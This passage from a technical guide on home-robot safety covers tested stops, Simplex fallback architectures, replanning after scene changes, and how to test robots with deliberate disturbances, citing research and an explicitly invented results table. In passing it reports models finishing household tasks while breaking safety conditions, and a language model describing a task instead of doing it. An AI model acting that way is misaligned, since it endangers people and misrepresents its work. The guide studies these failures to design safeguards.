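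A successor, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), replaces the motion-capture markers with cameras and the worst-case speed limit with a learned prediction. The researchers trained a network to predict where 13 joints of a person's body would be over the next 0.4 seconds. They used separate recordings to find how large a margin each prediction needed to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The resulting spaces had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those based on a 2.0 m/s limit, so the arm should have to stop less often.

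The smaller spaces have a weaker guarantee. On test recordings, joints fell outside the predicted space 0.016% of the time, about 32 times as often as with the speed limit. Thumm and colleagues then placed the failed predictions around a simulated arm and calculated a rate of fewer than 9.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, just inside the range industry commonly requires for such robots. They assumed that a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour, and more time would raise the rate roughly in proportion. They also removed test data in which anyone moved faster than 2.0 m/s.

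A more serious restriction for a home robot is that the method assumes exactly one person is present throughout, so it does not yet cover the child walking into the corridor. The prediction also takes a median of 66 milliseconds, much longer than SaRA's calculation, and somebody moving at 2.0 m/s travels 13 cm in that time.

Factory engineers have also used the energy limits without running the test live. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) analysed the recorded movements of a deployed robot and found a peak energy of 0.295 joules, below the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand. The analysis covers only those movements, and a learned controller may produce others.

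### What a tested stop does not cover

If the sensors miss someone in plain view, the robot may drive into her even though every movement passed the test.

The test also checks only where bodies and robot parts can be, so it cannot detect a swapped cup. It does not enforce the rule against entering an occupied corridor either, since it would let the robot drive to within about 1 m of the child. The plan checker and the monitor still have to handle both.

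### Simplex

The arm's stop is an example of Simplex, a general design that engineers developed in the 1990s for industrial process control. In a Simplex system, an advanced controller does the work but is too complex to verify, while a simple baseline controller does little except keep the system safe. A switch hands control to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such designs matter more as controllers include more unverified machine learning.

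In a home robot, the language model and the vision-language-action model would together form the advanced controller, and a short braking program could be the baseline. The switch to the baseline is difficult to time. If it happens only when the robot is 0.5 m from the child, even a perfect braking program may not stop the robot in time.

The original design requires engineers to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. This is feasible for a braking program but hard for a more capable backup, such as one that steers round people. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. The switch tests what the controllers propose, so it needs no information about how either one works. Similarly, the arm's software tests each braking manoeuvre before relying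 on it.

Mehmood and colleagues applied the method to groups of simulated robots and to F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre that keeps it flying.

### Choosing the fallback

The induction works for any machine that can always reach a state where it can safely stay. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the arm's test to other robots that meet this condition. Standing still is usually safe for an arm that is bolted to a table and holding nothing, but it may not be for a robot holding a full cup or one whose gripper is touching someone.

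There are also several ways to stand still. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it. Category 2 brakes under power and leaves the power on. A builder can compare them with the two main alternatives to stopping:

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main danger |
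|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Works even if the control software has failed | The arm may sag before its brakes hold, and some grippers open |
| Brake, then cut the power | The robot stops along a controlled path | It may still drop its load or lose its balance afterwards |
| Brake and keep the power on | The robot keeps its grip and balance | A control fault could start it moving again |
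| Retreat | Gives a person room or frees a trapped hand | Somebody may be behind the robot |
| Set the load down | Leaves nothing to drop or spill | Takes several seconds, needs a free surface and leaves the load within reach |

If a robot carrying a full cup of water brakes from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 seconds, the water's surface tilts by almost 10 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the water rises by about 7 mm at one side, and sloshing can roughly double that, so a cup filled to within 1 cm of the rim will probably spill. If the robot takes a full second to brake, the water rises by about 2 mm, or 4 mm with sloshing, and stays in the cup.

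The gentle stop needs more room. In the corridor example, it increases the time between reading and standstill from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds, and the robot has to start braking when the child is about 2.3 m away instead of just under 1 m. A builder can have the robot test the gentle stop before each step and keep the hard stop for a child who appears at close range, since spilling water in front of her is better than driving into her.

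Handing the cup over is harder because it requires contact. A robot that froze whenever a hand came near could never complete the handover. In *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, the robot stops before anyone can touch it when it only has to reach for something or move an object. In handovers, it instead slows to 5 millimetres per second before contact. At that speed, the last 5 centimetres would take 10 seconds, so it may be more practical for the robot to hold the cup still and let the person reach for it.

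Freezing halfway through handing someone a cup of water is risky. If the robot keeps its grip closed, the person pulls against a rigid arm and spills the water when the cup comes free. If the robot cuts the power and its gripper opens, the cup may fall before the person has hold of it. A better fallback is to keep the arm still and release the cup only when a force sensor in the wrist shows that the person is carrying its weight.

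Freezing can also prolong an injury. An arm that has trapped a hand against the table may keep pressing if it holds its position under power. SARA shield limits the energy of the initial impact but relies on a separate system to handle the pressure that follows. In their collision tests, Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor that triggered a response within 0.1 seconds. A home robot likewise needs a way to detect a trapped hand and back off.

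The fallback should therefore depend on the step and on which fact has failed:

| Situation | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|
| Someone blocks the way to the counter and the gripper is empty | Brake and wait |
| The gripper has trapped a hand against the counter | Open the gripper and back away slowly |
| A child enters the corridor well ahead of a robot with a full cup | Brake gently, keep the power on, and back out if the way is clear |
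| A child appears directly in front of the robot | Brake hard and accept the spill |
| The person lets go of the cup during the handover | Keep the grip closed and hold still |
| The cup may contain something other than water | Hold it out of the child's reach and call an adult |

As the last case shows, setting the load down is not always the cautious choice. If the robot puts a cup of cleaning fluid on the table and leaves, anyone can drink it.

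Most of these responses depend on further facts about the scene. Backing out of the corridor is safe only if nobody has come in behind the robot, and setting the cup down requires space on the table. The builder has to add these facts to the list that the robot watches. The test described above covers only braking along the path the robot was already following, so a retreat needs its own test.

### When the new plan goes out of date too

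After a fallback, a robot may be unable to resume its old plan. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) observes that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue, so it may need to recover, end the task safely or get help. Any new plan needs its own check, and the scene can change again while the software is planning and checking.

Suppose planning and checking take 20 seconds, close to the average for a first plan in MAESTRO. Suppose also that relevant changes come at random, once every 30 seconds on average. The probability that nothing relevant changes before the robot starts is

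P = e^(−20/30) ≈ 0.51,

so about half of the plans are still valid when they are ready. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the average number of attempts is 1/P, or about two. Planning time has a large effect:

| Time to plan and check | Plans still valid at the start | Average attempts | Average time until a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 85% | 1.2 | 6 s |
| 20 s | 51% | 1.9 | 39 s |
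| 60 s | 14% | 7.4 | 7.4 minutes |

The last column assumes the robot discovers a change only when it re-checks the finished plan. If it monitors the relevant facts while it plans and restarts as soon as one changes, the average for a 20-second planner falls from 39 to about 28 seconds.

These figures cover only the time until the robot starts, and the plan can still fail after that. Real changes also come in clusters. A child who has just moved the cup may well move it again, and then the robot will need more attempts than the formula gives. Someone who deliberately keeps changing the scene could prevent the robot from ever starting.

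A robot therefore needs rules for giving up:

1. **Reach a safe state before planning.** The robot should be somewhere it can wait, outside the corridor and with a secure grip on the cup, so that a slow plan costs only time.
2. **Replace as little as possible.** If the corridor is occupied but the robot already has the cup, it needs a new route, and a route takes far less time to compute than a complete plan.
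3. **Start again only for relevant changes.** A change that affects no fact on the new plan's list is no reason to discard it.
4. **Avoid a fact that keeps failing.** If the corridor has been occupied twice, the robot should take another route or wait until the corridor has stayed empty for a while.
5. **Never relax the check to get a plan through.** The robot must not drop a safety rule or accept older readings because earlier attempts failed.
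6. **Limit both the attempts and the total time.** With the 20-second planner, three attempts in a row fail about 12% of the time and five about 3%, so a limit between these would rarely end an errand that had a good chance of succeeding.
7. **Tell a person what went wrong.** "I can't bring the water because someone is in the corridor" lets her solve the problem or fetch the cup herself.

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) built a version of the last two rules into a system that uses a language model to direct physical robots. The model sometimes described how to do a task without attempting it, so they added a second model that reads the log and can prompt the first to continue. They also instructed the second model to stop after a reasonable effort if the robot is blocked, and to report the cause instead of forcing more attempts.

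Here a language model judges what counts as a reasonable effort, and Lima and colleagues found that their system made errors in following instructions and was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A counter and a clock in ordinary software enforce the limit more reliably, and the language model can still write the explanation.

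## Testing with deliberate scene changes

Even a robot with re-checks, monitors and a tested stop may carry on after its plan has become unsafe. To find out how often this happens, the builder can change the scene on purpose, at known moments, and record how the robot responds.

### Running the test

1. Choose changes of each kind, and write down the correct response to each before the trials begin. If a child enters the corridor, the robot should wait. If somebody pushes the cup along the counter, it should follow the cup and carry on. Include harmless changes, such as a cushion falling off the sofa, because a robot that stops for everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
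2. Tie each change to an event in the errand, such as the checker accepting the plan. Clock times work less well because the robot doesn't always move at the same speed.
3. Pair every trial with one that has the same starting layout and command but no change. If the robot also drops the cup in the unchanged trial, the change may not be to blame.
4. Keep everything else in the pair alike. If an operator walks into the kitchen to swap the cups, the operator should also walk in during the unchanged trial and touch nothing. Otherwise, the robot may be reacting to the operator.
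5. Measure the outcome with equipment the robot doesn't use, such as a separate overhead camera. If the robot's person detector misses somebody, its own log will show a normal crossing.

For the cup errand, the changes could be as follows:

| Injection point | Arrival | Moved object | Substitution | Robot's own accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the check | A child enters the corridor | The cup moves to the far end of the counter | An identical cup replaces the first | The robot knocks a chair into the corridor |
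| During the approach | A child stands at the counter | The cup moves 10 cm | A cup of another colour replaces the first | The arm knocks a second cup over |
| Just before contact | A hand reaches for the cup | The cup moves 2 cm | An identical cup replaces the first | The gripper tips the cup |
| While carrying | A child walks towards the robot | A chair blocks the corridor | Somebody replaces the water in the cup | Water spills on the floor |

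No real child should take part in these tests. A padded dummy on a rail can stand in for the child, and coloured water can replace the cleaning fluid. Liu and colleagues recommend starting in a simulator, then testing with realistic sensor conditions, and only then using a complete physical robot. For dangerous physical tests, they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

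### What to record

| Measure | Definition | Trials that count |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe continuation | The robot keeps going with a step that the change has made unsafe, beyond the time allowed for stopping | Those with a change that requires a response |
| False stop | The robot interrupts a plan that is still safe | Unchanged trials and those with a harmless change |
| Detection delay | Time from the change to the start of the robot's response | Those in which the robot responds |
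| Clearance | Distance to the nearest person when the robot comes to rest | Those with a person nearby |
| Task success | The robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety rule | All |
| Recovery | The robot finishes the errand safely after an interruption | Those in which it stops or changes its plan |

A detector that picks up only obvious changes can have a short average delay, so the assessor should report the number of missed changes alongside the average. The assessor should also report the longest delay, because one slow response can injure somebody. If the correct response is to give up and tell a person, the assessor should count that as a success even though the task fails.

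### Why the success rate misleads

A robot can finish its task by ignoring a danger. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on simulated household tasks. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% without breaking a safety condition. When prompted to identify the risks before planning, it completed only 53.8%, and the share of all tasks completed safely stayed at 33.8%.

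Checking only the final scene can also miss a danger. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards. The plate ends up clean, so the robot would pass a check at the end. Their benchmark instead tests each safety condition at the step where it matters.

Overall success rates also don't show how well a robot recovers from errors. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Supervision*, compared planners on household tasks with deliberate disturbances. Claude Opus 4.6 and a much smaller model trained on examples of recovery each completed 16 of the 21 test tasks (76%). After an invalid step, however, the small model recovered and finished the task 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude. With only 21 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for each model's overall success rate is wide, from about 53% to 92%.

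A low rate of unsafe behaviour can be misleading, because a robot that refuses every command never does anything unsafe. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how much a defence reduces ordinary task success, how often it wrongly stops the robot, how much delay and computing it adds, how often it intervenes, and how often the robot recovers. They also ask whether the planner and its monitor share a model or data source, since one fault could then cause errors in both.

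### Disturbing a robot arm in mid-task

*Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful example of how to time the changes. It tests a method that helps a vision-language-action model recover without retraining. When the method detects that something is wrong, it goes back to a recent moment when the run still looked normal and generates images of how the model would have continued from there. It then moves the arm, and any displaced objects that matter, to match that imagined continuation, and returns control to the model.

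To test physical disturbances in simulation, the researchers first ran each model 20 times per task without disturbances to measure how long each phase took. They then introduced one disturbance per run, 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through the relevant phase, so that fast and slow models met it at comparable stages. If the gripper came within 6 cm of an object that was due to move or tip, the change happened immediately, which ensured that it always came before contact.

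Each figure below for the model π0.5 covers 600 simulated runs:

| Disturbance | Success alone | Success with the recovery method |
|---|---|---|
| Arm knocked off course | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Gripper forced open while carrying | 65.0% | 90.2% |
| Target moved 12 cm before the arm reached it | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| Target tipped over | 28.0% | 86.3% |

In these runs, the simulator put displaced objects back directly. Adjusting for how often the arm could have picked them up lowers the average with the recovery method from 88.2% to 81.9%.

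In other runs, the researchers changed the instruction instead of the scene, telling π0.5 to pick up a different cube. It succeeded in 87 of 100 runs when the new instruction came early and in none when it came at either of the two later points. The 29% average doesn't show this effect of timing. With the recovery method, π0.5 succeeded in at least 97 of 100 runs at every point.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 paired trials on a physical arm, 20 for each of three kinds of instruction change and two kinds of physical disturbance. Each pair used the same layout and, where the arm was knocked, the same recorded knock. With the recovery method, five trials ended in a collision or an operator's emergency stop, compared with 21 without it. This count is closer to a safety measure than the success rate is.

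The physical trials don't show whether the arm can react in time. When the operator rearranged the objects, the software froze the arm and checked the scene again only after the operator had finished, but a person in a kitchen won't wait for the robot to pause. The simulated tests left out runs in which a tipped object ended up beyond the arm's reach, so they didn't test whether the robot would stop trying when it couldn't recover the object. Moving objects back may also be wrong in a home, where somebody may have moved them for a reason.

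### Disturbing the camera images

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, altered the robot's camera images but not the objects in the scene. In simulation, they added fog or one of four kinds of blur to both cameras' images, starting at a random point between 30% and 70% of the length of an undisturbed run. A detector compared the model's internal representation of each new image with that of the previous one and raised an alarm if the difference was unusually large.

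| Result | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted runs with a first alarm at or after the disruption | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Disrupted runs with an alarm before the disruption | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Undisturbed runs with an alarm | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Average delay, in calls to the model | 0.13 | 0.74 |

For GR00T, the detector caught 92% of runs with Gaussian blur but only 31.5% of those with motion blur, so an overall detection rate depends on which disruptions the tester chose. It also depends on which alarms count as detections. If Lee and colleagues had counted every alarm in a disrupted run, the detector would have appeared to catch 99.9% of the disruptions for SmolVLA.

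The delays are also shorter than they would be in practice, because each disruption began exactly when the model was due to receive a new image. The test therefore left out the time a change can go unseen between images. An assessor should also start changes between images.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when most errands go undisturbed. Suppose something relevant changes in 100 of 1,000 errands. At SmolVLA's rates, the detector would respond to about 91 of the changes and raise false alarms in about 240 of the 900 undisturbed errands. Lee and colleagues could tolerate this because an alarm only started their adaptation method, and success on undisturbed tasks hardly changed. The same false-alarm rate would be far too high if every alarm stopped the robot.

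Their adaptation method pulls the model back towards movements it had planned before the image changed. This raised average success under disruption from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T. The method makes sense when fog hides a scene that is otherwise the same. But if somebody has moved the cup, the earlier movements are out of date, so these results cannot replace a test with real scene changes.

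On a physical robot, Lee and colleagues also turned off the lights or covered one camera with mesh, pausing the robot for three seconds each time. A builder can run similar trials to see how a monitor responds when its readings become unreliable.

### Household safety benchmarks

Several benchmarks include hazards that appear after the robot has started, but the robot usually causes or uncovers them itself. In IS-Bench, which has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, a robot may open a cabinet and find a dirty plate, or turn on a stove and have to remember to turn it off. Lu and colleagues state that its simulator includes only changes caused by the robot's actions, not human activity. The model controlling the robot also chooses one action at a time and receives new images after each, so no approved plan has time to go out of date.

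In *CAPSafe* (2026), another household benchmark, 67% of unsafe tasks involved hazards during execution, 19% involved hazards afterwards and 14% involved both. A hazard during execution can come from the robot's own mistake, so the 67% does not measure how often other people changed the scene.

*EMBGuard* (2026) uses injury records to choose seven categories of household risk, but excludes collisions because it treats them as a matter for motion planning. Its test set would therefore not include a child walking into the corridor. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) mentions the HAZARD Challenge, a test in which the surroundings change during the task, but fire, flood and wind cause those changes.

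Yuan and colleagues come closest to the test needed for the cup errand. They extended tasks like those in IS-Bench by moving objects, opening or closing things, and switching appliances on or off. They also made some of the robot's actions fail. But they change the surroundings before the planner chooses its next action, so the planner has a chance to notice. A test of the gap between checking and acting has to make the change after the checker has approved the action. Yuan and colleagues also used only changes from which the robot could recover, so their test, too, has no case in which the robot should abandon the task.

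### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 100 independent trials without an unsafe continuation. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%. For n trials without a failure, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials with no unsafe continuation | Highest plausible rate |
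|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 100 trials raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%.

These rates are per scene change. If somebody enters the corridor in 18% of errands, as in the earlier example, a 3% rate means an unsafe continuation in about one errand in 190. A robot that ran ten errands a day would have one about every 19 days. Completing 100 trials without an unsafe continuation is therefore weak evidence of safety when the hazard could injure a child.

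The trials must also be independent, and their scene changes must resemble those the robot will meet. Running the same simulation 100 times with identical settings only repeats one result, as with the identical cases in PIER's synthetic test. If an assessor spreads 96 trials evenly over the 16 combinations in the table of changes, each combination gets six. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% for the whole set, but the rate for any one combination could still plausibly be as high as 39%.

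Pairing the trials makes it easier to compare two versions of a robot. Lee and colleagues gave both versions the same starting states and disruptions, then looked only at the runs in which one version succeeded and the other failed. Suppose a builder tests an old and a new monitor on the same 100 changes. In eight trials only the old monitor fails, and in one trial only the new monitor fails. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

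### Searching for the worst moment

Testers can estimate how well the robot copes with accidents by changing the scene at random times, but an attacker chooses the moment. Even if the robot takes a last look at the cup at second 14.5, someone could swap it for a cup of another colour in the half second before the grasp without the robot noticing. If a tester swaps the cups at a random moment in each 60-second errand, the chance of hitting that half second is 0.5/60, or about 0.8%. The chance that 100 such trials all miss it is 43%, and the robot could then pass with a perfect score.

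A simulator lets the builder look for such moments systematically:

1. Run the errand without a change and record when each image, check and movement begins.
2. Repeat it with the same change one second later each time, which takes about 60 runs. Add runs in which the change comes immediately after each recorded image and check.
3. Score each run by the clearance left or the detection delay. A pass or fail does not show which of two successful runs came closer to harm.
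4. Search around the worst results in steps of 0.1 seconds, then 0.01.
5. Repeat the search with other walking speeds, computing delays and layouts, including runs in which the robot has to replan.
6. Reproduce the worst cases on the physical robot with a dummy.

Step 2 needs the extra runs because the detection delay jumps from almost nothing to nearly the full interval as soon as a check has passed. A search that assumes nearby times give similar results could miss this jump.

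As in any timing test, the simulated world must keep moving while the robot's models compute. Even a thorough search finds only the worst of the cases it tried. Its results belong in a separate column from the random trials, since the formula for the highest plausible rate does not apply to moments chosen because they looked dangerous.

### A results table for the cup errand

The figures below are invented to show how a builder could report 500 trials with a scene change and the 500 unchanged trials paired with them. In the second corridor test, the dummy enters 5 m ahead of the robot and approaches at 1.6 m/s.

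| Trial (invented results) | Trials | Cup reached table | Unsafe continuations | False stops | Median delay (longest) | Smallest clearance | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 485 | – | 10 | – | – | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless: another cup put on the counter while the robot is carrying | 100 | 95 | – | 4 | – | – | 3 of 4 |
| Dummy enters the corridor after the check | 100 | 90 | 0 | – | 10.1 s (10.4 s) | 1.5 m | 90 of 100 |
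| Dummy enters the corridor while the robot is crossing | 100 | 86 | 2 | – | 0.15 s (1.9 s) | 0.5 m | 86 of 100 |
| Cup pushed 2 cm just before contact | 100 | 94 | 0 | – | 0.3 s (0.8 s) | – | 94 of 100 |
| Identical cup swapped in during the approach | 100 | 98 | 95 | – | 0.6 s (1.1 s), in 5 trials | – | 3 of 5 |

A cup reached the table in 92% of trials across the last four rows, but that figure includes deliveries of the wrong cup. The row with the swapped cups had the most deliveries. The robot noticed five of those swaps, because the new cup stood slightly out of place, and delivered the wrong cup in the other 95 trials. A result like this would be a reason to change the plan so that the robot fills the cup itself.

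The 10-second delay in the first corridor test was harmless because the robot was still outside when it found the dummy. The 1.9-second delay in the second test was not harmless, even though the robot stopped half a metre short, because if the dummy had entered 4 m ahead instead of 5 m, it would have reached the robot before the robot stopped.
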